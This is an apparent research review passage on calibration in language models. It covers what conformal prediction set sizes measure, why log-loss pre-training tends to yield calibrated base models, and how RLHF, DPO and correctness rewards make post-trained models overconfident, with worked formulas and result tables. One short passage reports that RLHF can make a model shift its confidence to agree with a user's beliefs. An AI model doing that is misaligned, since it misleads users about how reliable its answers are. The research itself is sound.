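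The limit rises when the confidence score better separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues adjusted the score using signals from inside the model, and an average of 75% of the answers the model gave were correct across six datasets.

### Does a larger set mean more uncertainty?

For a single model on a single task, larger prediction sets tend to go with more errors. Ye and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by the size of InternLM 7B's prediction set and measured how often the model's first choice was right.

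| Set size | Accuracy, LAC | Accuracy, APS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 13.4% | no sets |

Set size also tracks how hard people find a task. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), participants who used prediction sets to help them label emotions in short texts did worse on texts with larger sets. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports larger sets on benchmarks where ten sampled answers disagree more. This is weaker evidence that size tracks difficulty, because the method builds its sets from the same ten answers, and the set has one member when all ten agree.

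What a set's size indicates, however, depends on the score used to build the set. In the table, accuracy on questions with two-option sets is 60% under LAC and 82% under APS. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) found a similar dependence for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four-option MMLU questions. It compared a variant of APS with a score designed to favor one-option sets. Both had 95% coverage and an average set size of about 2.6, but 78% of the sets contained more than one option with the APS variant, compared with 54% with the other score. Someone who sends every question with several candidates to an expert would therefore send far more of them with the APS variant.

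The error rate can even reverse which of two questions looks more uncertain. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005, and those of another 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. With a LAC cutoff of 0.10, the prediction set has two options for the first question and one for the second. If a stricter error rate lowers the cutoff to 0.02, the set still has two options for the first question but has all four for the second.

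Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, express these influences in one formula:

$$E\,|C(x)| = \int P(\hat q \ge r)\; m(r)\; dr$$

Here $m(r)$ describes how many candidates of an average question have a score near $r$, and $P(\hat q \ge r)$ is the chance that the threshold is high enough to admit them, which happens when at most $k-1$ of the $n$ calibration scores fall below $r$. The average size therefore depends on the score, the error rate and the number of calibration questions. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) adds that, with little calibration data, the average size can vary considerably from one calibration sample to another.

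Some published set sizes measure something other than missing knowledge. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct needed all four options on MMLU at every error rate up to 50%. A random pair of options contains the correct one half the time, so at a 50% error rate a model with no knowledge would need only two. Ties among the scores could produce this result, as in the polarized model example. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on MMLU, the average size was 0.03 at an error rate of 90%, so nearly all its sets were empty. An empty set is the smallest possible, but it occurs when no option scores well enough to be included.

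In *TECP* (2025), prediction sets at an error rate of 10% contained, on average, about nine of the ten sampled answers, and this average hardly differed between models. *TECP* treats this as evidence that the method is stable. It also means that set size at this error rate is little help in telling which model is more certain.

The coverage guarantee also does not apply to individual questions. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the correct answer 97.5% of the time, while the sets for the remaining hard questions contain it 60% of the time, overall coverage is 90%. Yet the set for a hard question has a 40% chance of missing the correct answer. Xin and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping questions with similar meanings and letting the threshold vary between groups, but a guarantee for each question would require further assumptions.

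### One error level or all of them

Two papers from 2026 interpret set size more precisely. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, by Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, starts from the fact that size can take at most $K+1$ values for a question with $K$ options. With the LAC cutoff of 0.08 from the first example, questions with top probabilities of 0.93 and 0.999 both get a set of one, because no other option can reach the cutoff.

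To recover the lost detail, they give each option a conformal p-value:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s(x,y)}{n+1}$$

The prediction set for an error rate $\alpha$ contains the options with a p-value above $\alpha$, so the full list of p-values determines the sets for all error rates at once. Chau and colleagues treat these values as upper limits on probabilities. The distributions that respect all the limits form a credal set, and a wider credal set means more uncertainty. They set the largest p-value to 1, since otherwise no distribution would satisfy the limits. One of their measures of width, generalized Hartley nonspecificity, averages the logarithm of the set size over all error rates:

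$$\text{GH} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (\pi_j - \pi_{j+1}) \log_2 j$$

where $\pi_1 \ge \dots \ge \pi_K$ are the sorted p-values and $\pi_{K+1} = 0$. For p-values of 1, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, GH is 0.12. For 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.03. At an error rate of 10%, both questions have a set of one.

The measures were tested on image classifiers. A program rejected the most uncertain images first, and the table gives the accuracy on the images it kept, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 90%. The conformal scores are LAC, and the set-size results are for whichever of three error rates did best.

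| Images | Set size | Top probability | GH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 84.3% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.1% |

GH beat set size on all four datasets, but the model's top probability also beat set size on three of them. When Chau and colleagues used APS or two related scores, the top probability beat all five of their credal measures in every rejection test. Set size was most obviously coarse when a classifier trained on ten kinds of object had to flag images of unfamiliar kinds. After Chau and colleagues replaced empty sets with the top label, every set at an error rate of 10% contained exactly one label, so size had an AUROC of 0.5, compared with 0.86 for the top probability.

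Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, defend a different use of set size, which is to measure information gain by how much the average size falls when a model receives additional information, such as a sharp image after a blurred one. Their proof assigns each set a loss equal to its size plus a penalty of $1/\lambda$ if the correct answer is missing. The set with the lowest expected loss contains exactly the options with a probability of at least $\lambda$, which is the set LAC produces when the model's probabilities are correct. In the first example, $\lambda$ is 0.08, so a miss adds as much loss as 12.5 extra options. The set of two omits options with a total probability of 0.10, so its expected loss is 2 + 0.10 × 12.5 = 3.25.

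The amount by which new information lowers the least possible expected cost is a measure of information, $I_\lambda$. Averaging it over all values of $\lambda$ gives exactly the mutual information of standard information theory:

$$I = \int_0^1 I_\lambda \, d\lambda$$

Zhang and Bates prove that new information reduces the average set size by an amount between the values of $I_\lambda$ at the cutoffs before and after the information is added, apart from terms for model error and differences in coverage. They also prove that a degraded version of the information can't shrink the sets more than the original does, again up to such terms.

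The two papers are compatible. Zhang and Bates show that a change in average set size at one error rate measures part of the information gained. Chau and colleagues show that using a single error rate discards detail that helps to rank individual questions. Neither paper tested language models. Zhang and Bates used 11 synthetic, image and tabular datasets. Their error term grows as a model's probabilities depart from the true ones, and this departure is the usual difficulty with language models.

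Neither result separates ambiguity from missing knowledge. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) expects set size to reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty, because the size comes from a single set of softmax probabilities, but notes that nobody has formalized the connection. Chau and colleagues describe their measures as totals that combine the effects of varying labels, model error and limited calibration data.

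In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) use a language model to play 20 Questions. Their program asks the question that should leave the smallest prediction sets on average. It identified the object more accurately, and with fewer questions, than a version that used the entropy of the model's probabilities. That entropy stayed almost flat during the game, although each reply should have reduced the uncertainty.

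Their method uses an upper limit on the true entropy that rises with the logarithm of the average set size. With four options and an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 0.56 nats for an average size of 1 and 1.18 nats for an average size of 2. Above an average size of about 2.5, it exceeds 1.39 nats, the highest entropy that four options can have. Because this is only an upper limit, a small average size shows that little uncertainty remains, but a large one doesn't show that much remains.

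## Why are pre-trained models often well calibrated?

A base model's probabilities often match how often its answers are correct, even though pre-training teaches it to predict text and doesn't mark its answers right or wrong. The usual explanation starts from the pre-training loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. This explanation is incomplete because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. Nakkiran and colleagues partly explain why real models are often calibrated anyway, with a theory that also predicts when calibration may fail.

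### Log loss and honest probabilities

For each token of the training text, the log loss (or cross-entropy) is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose "yes" follows a certain context 70% of the time and "no" follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of $q$ and "no" the rest has an expected loss of

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

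The slope of this curve is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.7$.

| Probability given to "yes" | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |
| 1 | infinite |

Overconfidence raises the average loss because the occasional "no" has a very high loss, 4.6 nats when the model gives "yes" a probability of $q = 0.99$. A rule that counted only correct guesses would give the same score for every $q$ above 0.5, since the model's best guess would always be "yes".

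The calculation assumes that the model can choose $q$ freely for each context. A real network can't, because it uses the same weights for all contexts. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing log loss doesn't guarantee calibration under such constraints. Their counterexample uses logistic regression to fit an S-shaped curve to data where the true probability is 0 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right. The curve can't follow these steps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

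Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. For example, if events with a predicted probability of 0.7 happen 60% of the time, replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. Once every prediction matches its observed frequency, no such replacement helps. A model can therefore be calibrated while far from the best possible predictor. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large networks roughly meet this condition because a few extra layers could carry out any simple correction, and thorough training should already have found it.

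The condition concerns the loss on new data, which may explain why Guo and colleagues found image classifiers so overconfident in 2017. Developers cared about accuracy, so they trained those classifiers to fit small datasets almost perfectly, often continuing after the loss on new images had begun to rise. Developers of language models use far more data and closely watch the loss on held-out text.

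Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument with a simpler correction. The correction multiplies the probability of every text above some probability threshold by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives these texts too much or too little probability in total, some factor lowers the loss. Training should therefore remove the mismatch in any model flexible enough to learn the correction. The absence of this mismatch is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns only one threshold.

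### Multiple-choice questions

The argument about next-token probabilities applies almost directly when the answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 on base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Their questions included MMLU and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. In almost all cases, larger models were better calibrated, and putting five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, calibration error was not noticeably related to accuracy. Large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

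They also turned the BIG-Bench questions into true-or-false judgments, pairing each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Newer base models give similar results. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10 on MMLU for six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for their post-trained versions in chat format. Larger base models were not always better calibrated. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.06 and answered 49% of the questions correctly, while Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.10 and answered 73% correctly. These ECEs cover the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't comparable with an ECE computed only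 on the chosen answers.

### Calibration over meanings

Open questions are harder to explain, because pre-training compares tokens and never compares meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues connect the two with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and a complete answer and returns one of a finite number of classes. If $B$ groups answers by meaning, "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into the same class. As in semantic entropy, the probability of class $k$ for a question $x$, written $\pi_x(k)$, is the total probability of all the strings in it. The confidence is the probability of the most likely class, $k^*$, which answer frequency estimates from samples. The model is calibrated over the classes if

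$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $B_x(y)$ is its class. The definition works for any way of grouping answers, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping and not for another.

Suppose that on many questions a model's most likely meaning has a probability of 0.7, but this meaning is correct on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every answer with that meaning by 6/7, and that of every other answer by 4/3, would lower the probability of the most likely meaning to 0.6 and raise the total for the others to 0.4. The loss would rise by ln(7/6), or 0.154 nats, on the 60% of questions where the most likely meaning is correct, and fall by ln(4/3), or 0.288 nats, on the other 40%. On average, it would fall by 0.023 nats per question. The wording of the correct answer doesn't matter, because all wordings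 of a meaning get the same factor, and the adjustment doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when changing the probability of its most likely meaning, by an amount that depends only on that probability, cannot lower its loss. They also prove that a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. For a model that is 70% confident and right 69% of the time, the possible reduction is only 0.0002 nats, about a hundredth of the reduction in the example. Training therefore puts much less pressure on small errors than on large ones.

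### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can't adjust a whole answer at once, because it writes one token at a time. To lower the probability of a meaning, it has to change the probabilities of the tokens that lead to it. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the change for each possible next token $t$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(t) \;\propto\; p(t)\,\bigl[\,1 + (a-1)\,g(t)\,\bigr]$$

Here $g(t)$ is the probability that the finished answer will have the most likely meaning if $t$ comes next, and $a$ is the factor for that meaning relative to the others. In the example, $a$ is 6/7 divided by 4/3, or 0.643. Suppose the most likely meaning is Paris and the answer can begin in three ways.

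| First token | Probability | Chance that the answer will mean Paris | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lyon | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Each new probability is the old one times its factor, divided by the sum of these products, 0.75. After "The", the same rule lowers the chance of an answer that means Paris from 0.7 to 0.6. The total probability of Paris is now 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

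To make this adjustment, the network needs to estimate how likely its answer is to mean Paris, both before it writes anything and after each possible token. It doesn't need to compute whether Paris is correct. The theory therefore predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can easily predict its distribution of answers from the question alone. A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city, but for a long math problem it usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

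### What is proved and what is assumed

The explanation has three steps, and only one of them has a full proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration over meanings is equivalent to the absence of a loss-reducing adjustment | Proved for any grouping of answers |
| If a model can predict its own answers, the adjustments are easy to learn | Proved only that a small added circuit could compute them, given the predictions |
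| Pre-training leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumed, with a proof of a related but weaker result |

The assumption in the last row is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. But even if a circuit could exist, training may not produce it, so the evidence for the overall prediction has to come from experiments.

The prediction also covers only the probability of the most likely meaning. Calibrating the whole distribution over meanings would require ruling out a far larger family of adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues consider that family too large for a model to learn, so they don't expect full calibration.

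### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for GPT models.

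For each question, the researchers put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. The examples used one of three response styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or (for math only) step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers then grouped matching answers. A program compared short math answers as text, and for most other answers a post-trained Qwen3 model extracted the core answer and judged which ones meant the same. The confidence was the largest group's share of the 50 answers, and the researchers graded only that group's answer. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, fixing the width of its bell curve at 0.05 so that the results would resemble ordinary ECE.

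The theory predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly, and in nearly all of these evaluations they were. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on OpenMathInstruct-2, the calibration errors in the two direct styles were 0.024 and 0.030. Calibration was about as good for full sentences as for short phrases, although a full sentence can be worded in many more ways.

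Model size made little difference to calibration, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improves with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters. A small model may have trouble with the lettered format, which would affect its letter probabilities but not the agreement among answers it writes in its own words.

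Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The theory relies on log loss, so it predicts neither calibration nor miscalibration after training with preferences or rewards, which has a different objective.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which applies log loss to example responses. The other had gone through the same fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two models were better calibrated. This fits the theory's emphasis on the loss rather than on post-training as such. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO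 stage changed the training data as well as the loss.

When base models reasoned step by step on math problems, they became underconfident, although they were calibrated on the same problems when they answered at once. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, the confidence is 0.6. That is a good estimate of how often a single chain succeeds, but if the most common answer is right on nearly every such question, it is far too low as the probability that this answer is correct. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

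### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

The experiments so far compare types of model and styles of response, which differ in many ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed condition directly. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They sampled 50 answers per GSM8K question from a base model, reduced each to its final answer, and trained the added weights to produce those final answers straight from the question. If the model normally reasoned first, the adapted version had to skip the reasoning and predict the final answer it would have produced.

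They then measured how far the adapted model $p_\phi$ was from the original model's distribution of answers:

$$\text{gap} = E\bigl[-\ln p_\phi(B(z) \mid x)\bigr] - \text{SE}(x)$$

averaged over held-out questions. The first term is the adapted model's log loss on the original model's answers $z$, and the second is the original model's semantic entropy, the lowest loss that any predictor of those answers could reach. A gap of zero means perfect prediction of the distribution. The test needs no correct answers, because it compares the model only with itself.

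They repeated this for five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three response styles. Combinations of model and style with a small gap also had a small calibration error. The large gaps and large errors came from the reasoning style and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The smallest model's result is especially informative because response style alone would have predicted good calibration. However, there were only 15 combinations, all from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern is the contrast between reasoning and direct answers.

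### Limits of the explanation

Even perfect calibration over meanings is an average, so it can hide overconfidence on one kind of question and underconfidence on another, as in the earlier example of geography and politics. Adjusting answers based on confidence alone would not lower the loss, but adjusting the two kinds differently would, so training might remove the mismatch if the model could easily tell them apart. Nakkiran and colleagues use this argument to explain why one model can be calibrated on several datasets at once, since trivia and math questions are easy to distinguish. The argument gives no reason to expect this for subtler differences, such as which of two obscure facts the model learned from a mistaken source. The theory also doesn't predict how good the model's discrimination will be, since even a constant score can be calibrated.

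Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model must produce some false statements, even if its training text contains none. Their clearest example is arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but its distribution would then match the training text poorly and its loss would be higher.

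The theory strictly requires the test questions to come from the same distribution as the training text, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training data are broad enough to include most ordinary kinds of question. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, because a model that matches human text may repeat human misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that dataset when the model was shown the answer options, but this doesn't guarantee good calibration on open answers.

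Calibration can transfer poorly between tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on TriviaQA, the larger models' predicted probabilities were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where they were mostly too low. On one task, which asks for the last word of a passage, the probabilities were low for nearly every question.

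Good calibration on short answers also doesn't extend to long passages of generated text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own text with its log loss on human text. For a perfect model, the two would be equal. Earlier work had found that entropy per token rises and text quality falls as a model writes more. Cao measured this drift in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that errors built up at a similar rate in large and small models.

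## Why does post-training tend to make token probabilities overconfident?

Pre-training penalizes a model for giving an answer more probability than is warranted, but most post-training doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known evidence that calibration suffers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training, using the probability of each of the four option letters as a confidence score. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

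An ECE of 0.074 looks small because it averages over all four options. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on one option and is right 86.4% of the time, the accuracy OpenAI reports for GPT-4 on the whole of MMLU. The chosen options, a quarter of all the scores, have a gap of 0.136 between confidence and accuracy. The other options have a score of 0, but 4.5% of them are correct. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.136 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.068, compared with 0.136 for the chosen options alone. If the post-trained GPT-4 had similar accuracy on the subset, it was about as badly calibrated as this hypothetical model.

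Later OpenAI models also gave extreme probabilities. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. But the degree of overconfidence varies considerably between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

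### How preference training sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people choosing the better of two responses. A reward model learns from these choices to give each response a score, and the language model then learns to write responses with high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its original distribution $p_0$. Training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes

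$$E_{y \sim p}\bigl[r(y)\bigr] - \beta\, E_{y \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each original probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the first answer has a reward 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × $e^2$, or about 11, so its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.92. If the second answer has the reward 1 point higher instead, its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.83.

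| Penalty strength | Higher-reward answer, starting at 60% | Higher-reward answer, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the standard model of pairwise choices, a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the first answer in 73% of comparisons. With a weak penalty, the language model therefore becomes nearly certain of an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. The formula does not compare the new probability with how often the answer is correct. Real training may stop well short of this solution, but the reward pushes toward it throughout.

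DPO trains a model toward the same distribution as RLHF, but without a separate reward model. This is consistent with the poor calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in the DPO version of Mistral 7B.

If preference training mainly sharpens the distribution, raising the temperature should correct much of the overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on an RLHF version of their own base models. It looked very miscalibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. RLHF must therefore have preserved the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them fairly well.

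Adjusting the temperature is not guaranteed to undo the changes that post-training makes to token probabilities. Temperature divides every difference between logits by the same number, while training on a reward adds an amount that can vary from one difference to another. Temperature can therefore restore the original probabilities exactly only if the differences in reward are proportional to the original differences between logits. If the reward raises an answer above one to which the base model gave a higher probability, no temperature can restore the original order. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature can't repair.

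### Rewards that favor confident answers

Reward models also often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct, as Leng and colleagues found in work summarized by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Suppose such a model gives "It's Lyon" one point more than "I'm not sure, but it may be Lyon". By the formula above, training with a penalty strength of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 7.4. This directly changes how confident the text sounds, but it affects token probabilities less directly because both answers name the same city.

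Grading can have a similar effect even without a reward model. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in 60% of samples, Paris in 30% and Lyon in 10%. If training removes the abstentions and leaves the ratio of Paris to Lyon unchanged, Paris rises from 30% to 75% of samples, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

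Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that RLHF can make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs. They attribute all these effects to optimizing for accuracy without measuring calibration.

Some departure from the base model's distribution may be desirable. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated base model must make errors, which implies that a model that never makes false statements must be miscalibrated in their sense. But their definition of calibration concerns the total probability of whole texts above a threshold, so the result doesn't justify giving a wrong option letter a probability of 0.99.

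### Rewarding only correct answers

For math and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training with this reward inherently leads to overconfidence.

The proof starts from the fact that the average reward on a question equals the total probability of all correct responses. This total can't exceed 1, and a model can reach 1 by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Without a term that rewards variety, the objective doesn't penalize this.

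Ma and colleagues claim a stronger result, a proof that every optimal solution collapses onto one response. But their detailed derivation shows only that the reward allows this collapse, because any distribution over correct responses is equally good. For example, three correct responses with a third of the probability each earn the same average reward as one correct response with all of it.

Training on rewards can concentrate probability on one correct response even when another earns the same reward. Suppose a simple model has one logit per response, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 for two correct responses and 0.5 for a wrong one. Each step of exact gradient ascent changes a response's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.5, so the first correct response's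 logit rises in proportion to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second's in proportion to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The first response pulls further ahead of the second until the wrong one has almost disappeared.

The overconfidence appears on new questions, since a probability of 1 on a correct answer to a training question is perfectly calibrated. Ma and colleagues argue that a model whose logits are far apart on a training question will also have them far apart on similar questions, because logits change smoothly with the input. But changing one number in a math problem can make the learned answer wrong while the probabilities stay almost as extreme.

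### Training or chat format?

The input to a post-trained model is usually a conversation, with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, while the input to a base model is plain text. Comparisons that change both the model and the format don't show which one damages calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects in June 2026 with six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They ran each tuned model on MMLU twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in chat format. Both prompts ended with "Answer:", and they measured the probabilities of the four answer letters.

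| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but this did not make up for the worse probabilities, and the average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.217.

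The effect of the chat format varies by model family, which the averages don't show. The format hurt calibration about as much as the tuning did in the two Llama models, but made almost no difference in Qwen3 4B. The conclusion that training is the main cause therefore depends on the Qwen and Gemma models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but their Brier scores are too high for that. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time in chat format and had a Brier score of 0.416, while an average over four options could not exceed about 0.36 at that accuracy. The figures are consistent with scoring only the chosen answer. If so, Gemma 3 4B was almost always certain of its answer, since a model that is always certain and wrong 42% of the time has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.42. It would also mean that comparing these figures with GPT-4's ECE of 0.074, which is an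 average over four options, understates how much post-training hurt GPT-4's calibration.

Fifteen of the 18 reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used only 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The large increases from tuning are too big to be explained by sampling error in a test of that size, but the small differences between formats are less certain.

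P(True) was also less well calibrated after tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model whether each of the four options was correct, one at a time. The average ECE was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 for the tuned models with a plain prompt and 0.288 in chat format. Compared with the plain prompt, the chat format lowered the error for three models and raised it for three.

The researchers suggest that the chat format matters because models trust their own answers too much. P(True) was on average 0.158 higher when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 0.076. This bias can explain overconfidence when a model judges an existing answer, but it explains less about the option probabilities in the table, because the researchers read those before the model had given any answer.

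### Confidence during reward training

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence while they trained Qwen3 8B on math problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples a group of responses to each problem, eight here, and reinforces those with a higher reward than the group's average. The model had already gone through post-training, and they applied no penalty for moving away from that starting point. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the scores became nearly identical.

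Ma and colleagues define confidence as the sequence likelihood, but their reported mean of 0.88 is implausibly high for a product of so many token probabilities. A 500-token solution would need an average token probability of 0.9997 to reach it. The reported values look more like a length-corrected score such as the geometric mean, which is high for any fluent text and need not match accuracy.

The rise in confidence also didn't worsen calibration on every measure. The table compares the model's results before and after training, both averaged over five sets of competition problems and on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming tasks. Positive calibration error (PCE) covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

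| Test | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Math, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Programming, before | 22.8% | 0.482 | 0.478 | 0.634 |
| Programming, after | 32.0% | 0.393 | 0.522 | 0.693 |

ECE fell because accuracy rose faster than confidence. On the 2024 AIME, for example, accuracy rose 15 points, from 27.5% to 42.5%, while mean confidence rose about 10 points. GRPO also lowered ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 14B in nine of ten cases across the five math sets.

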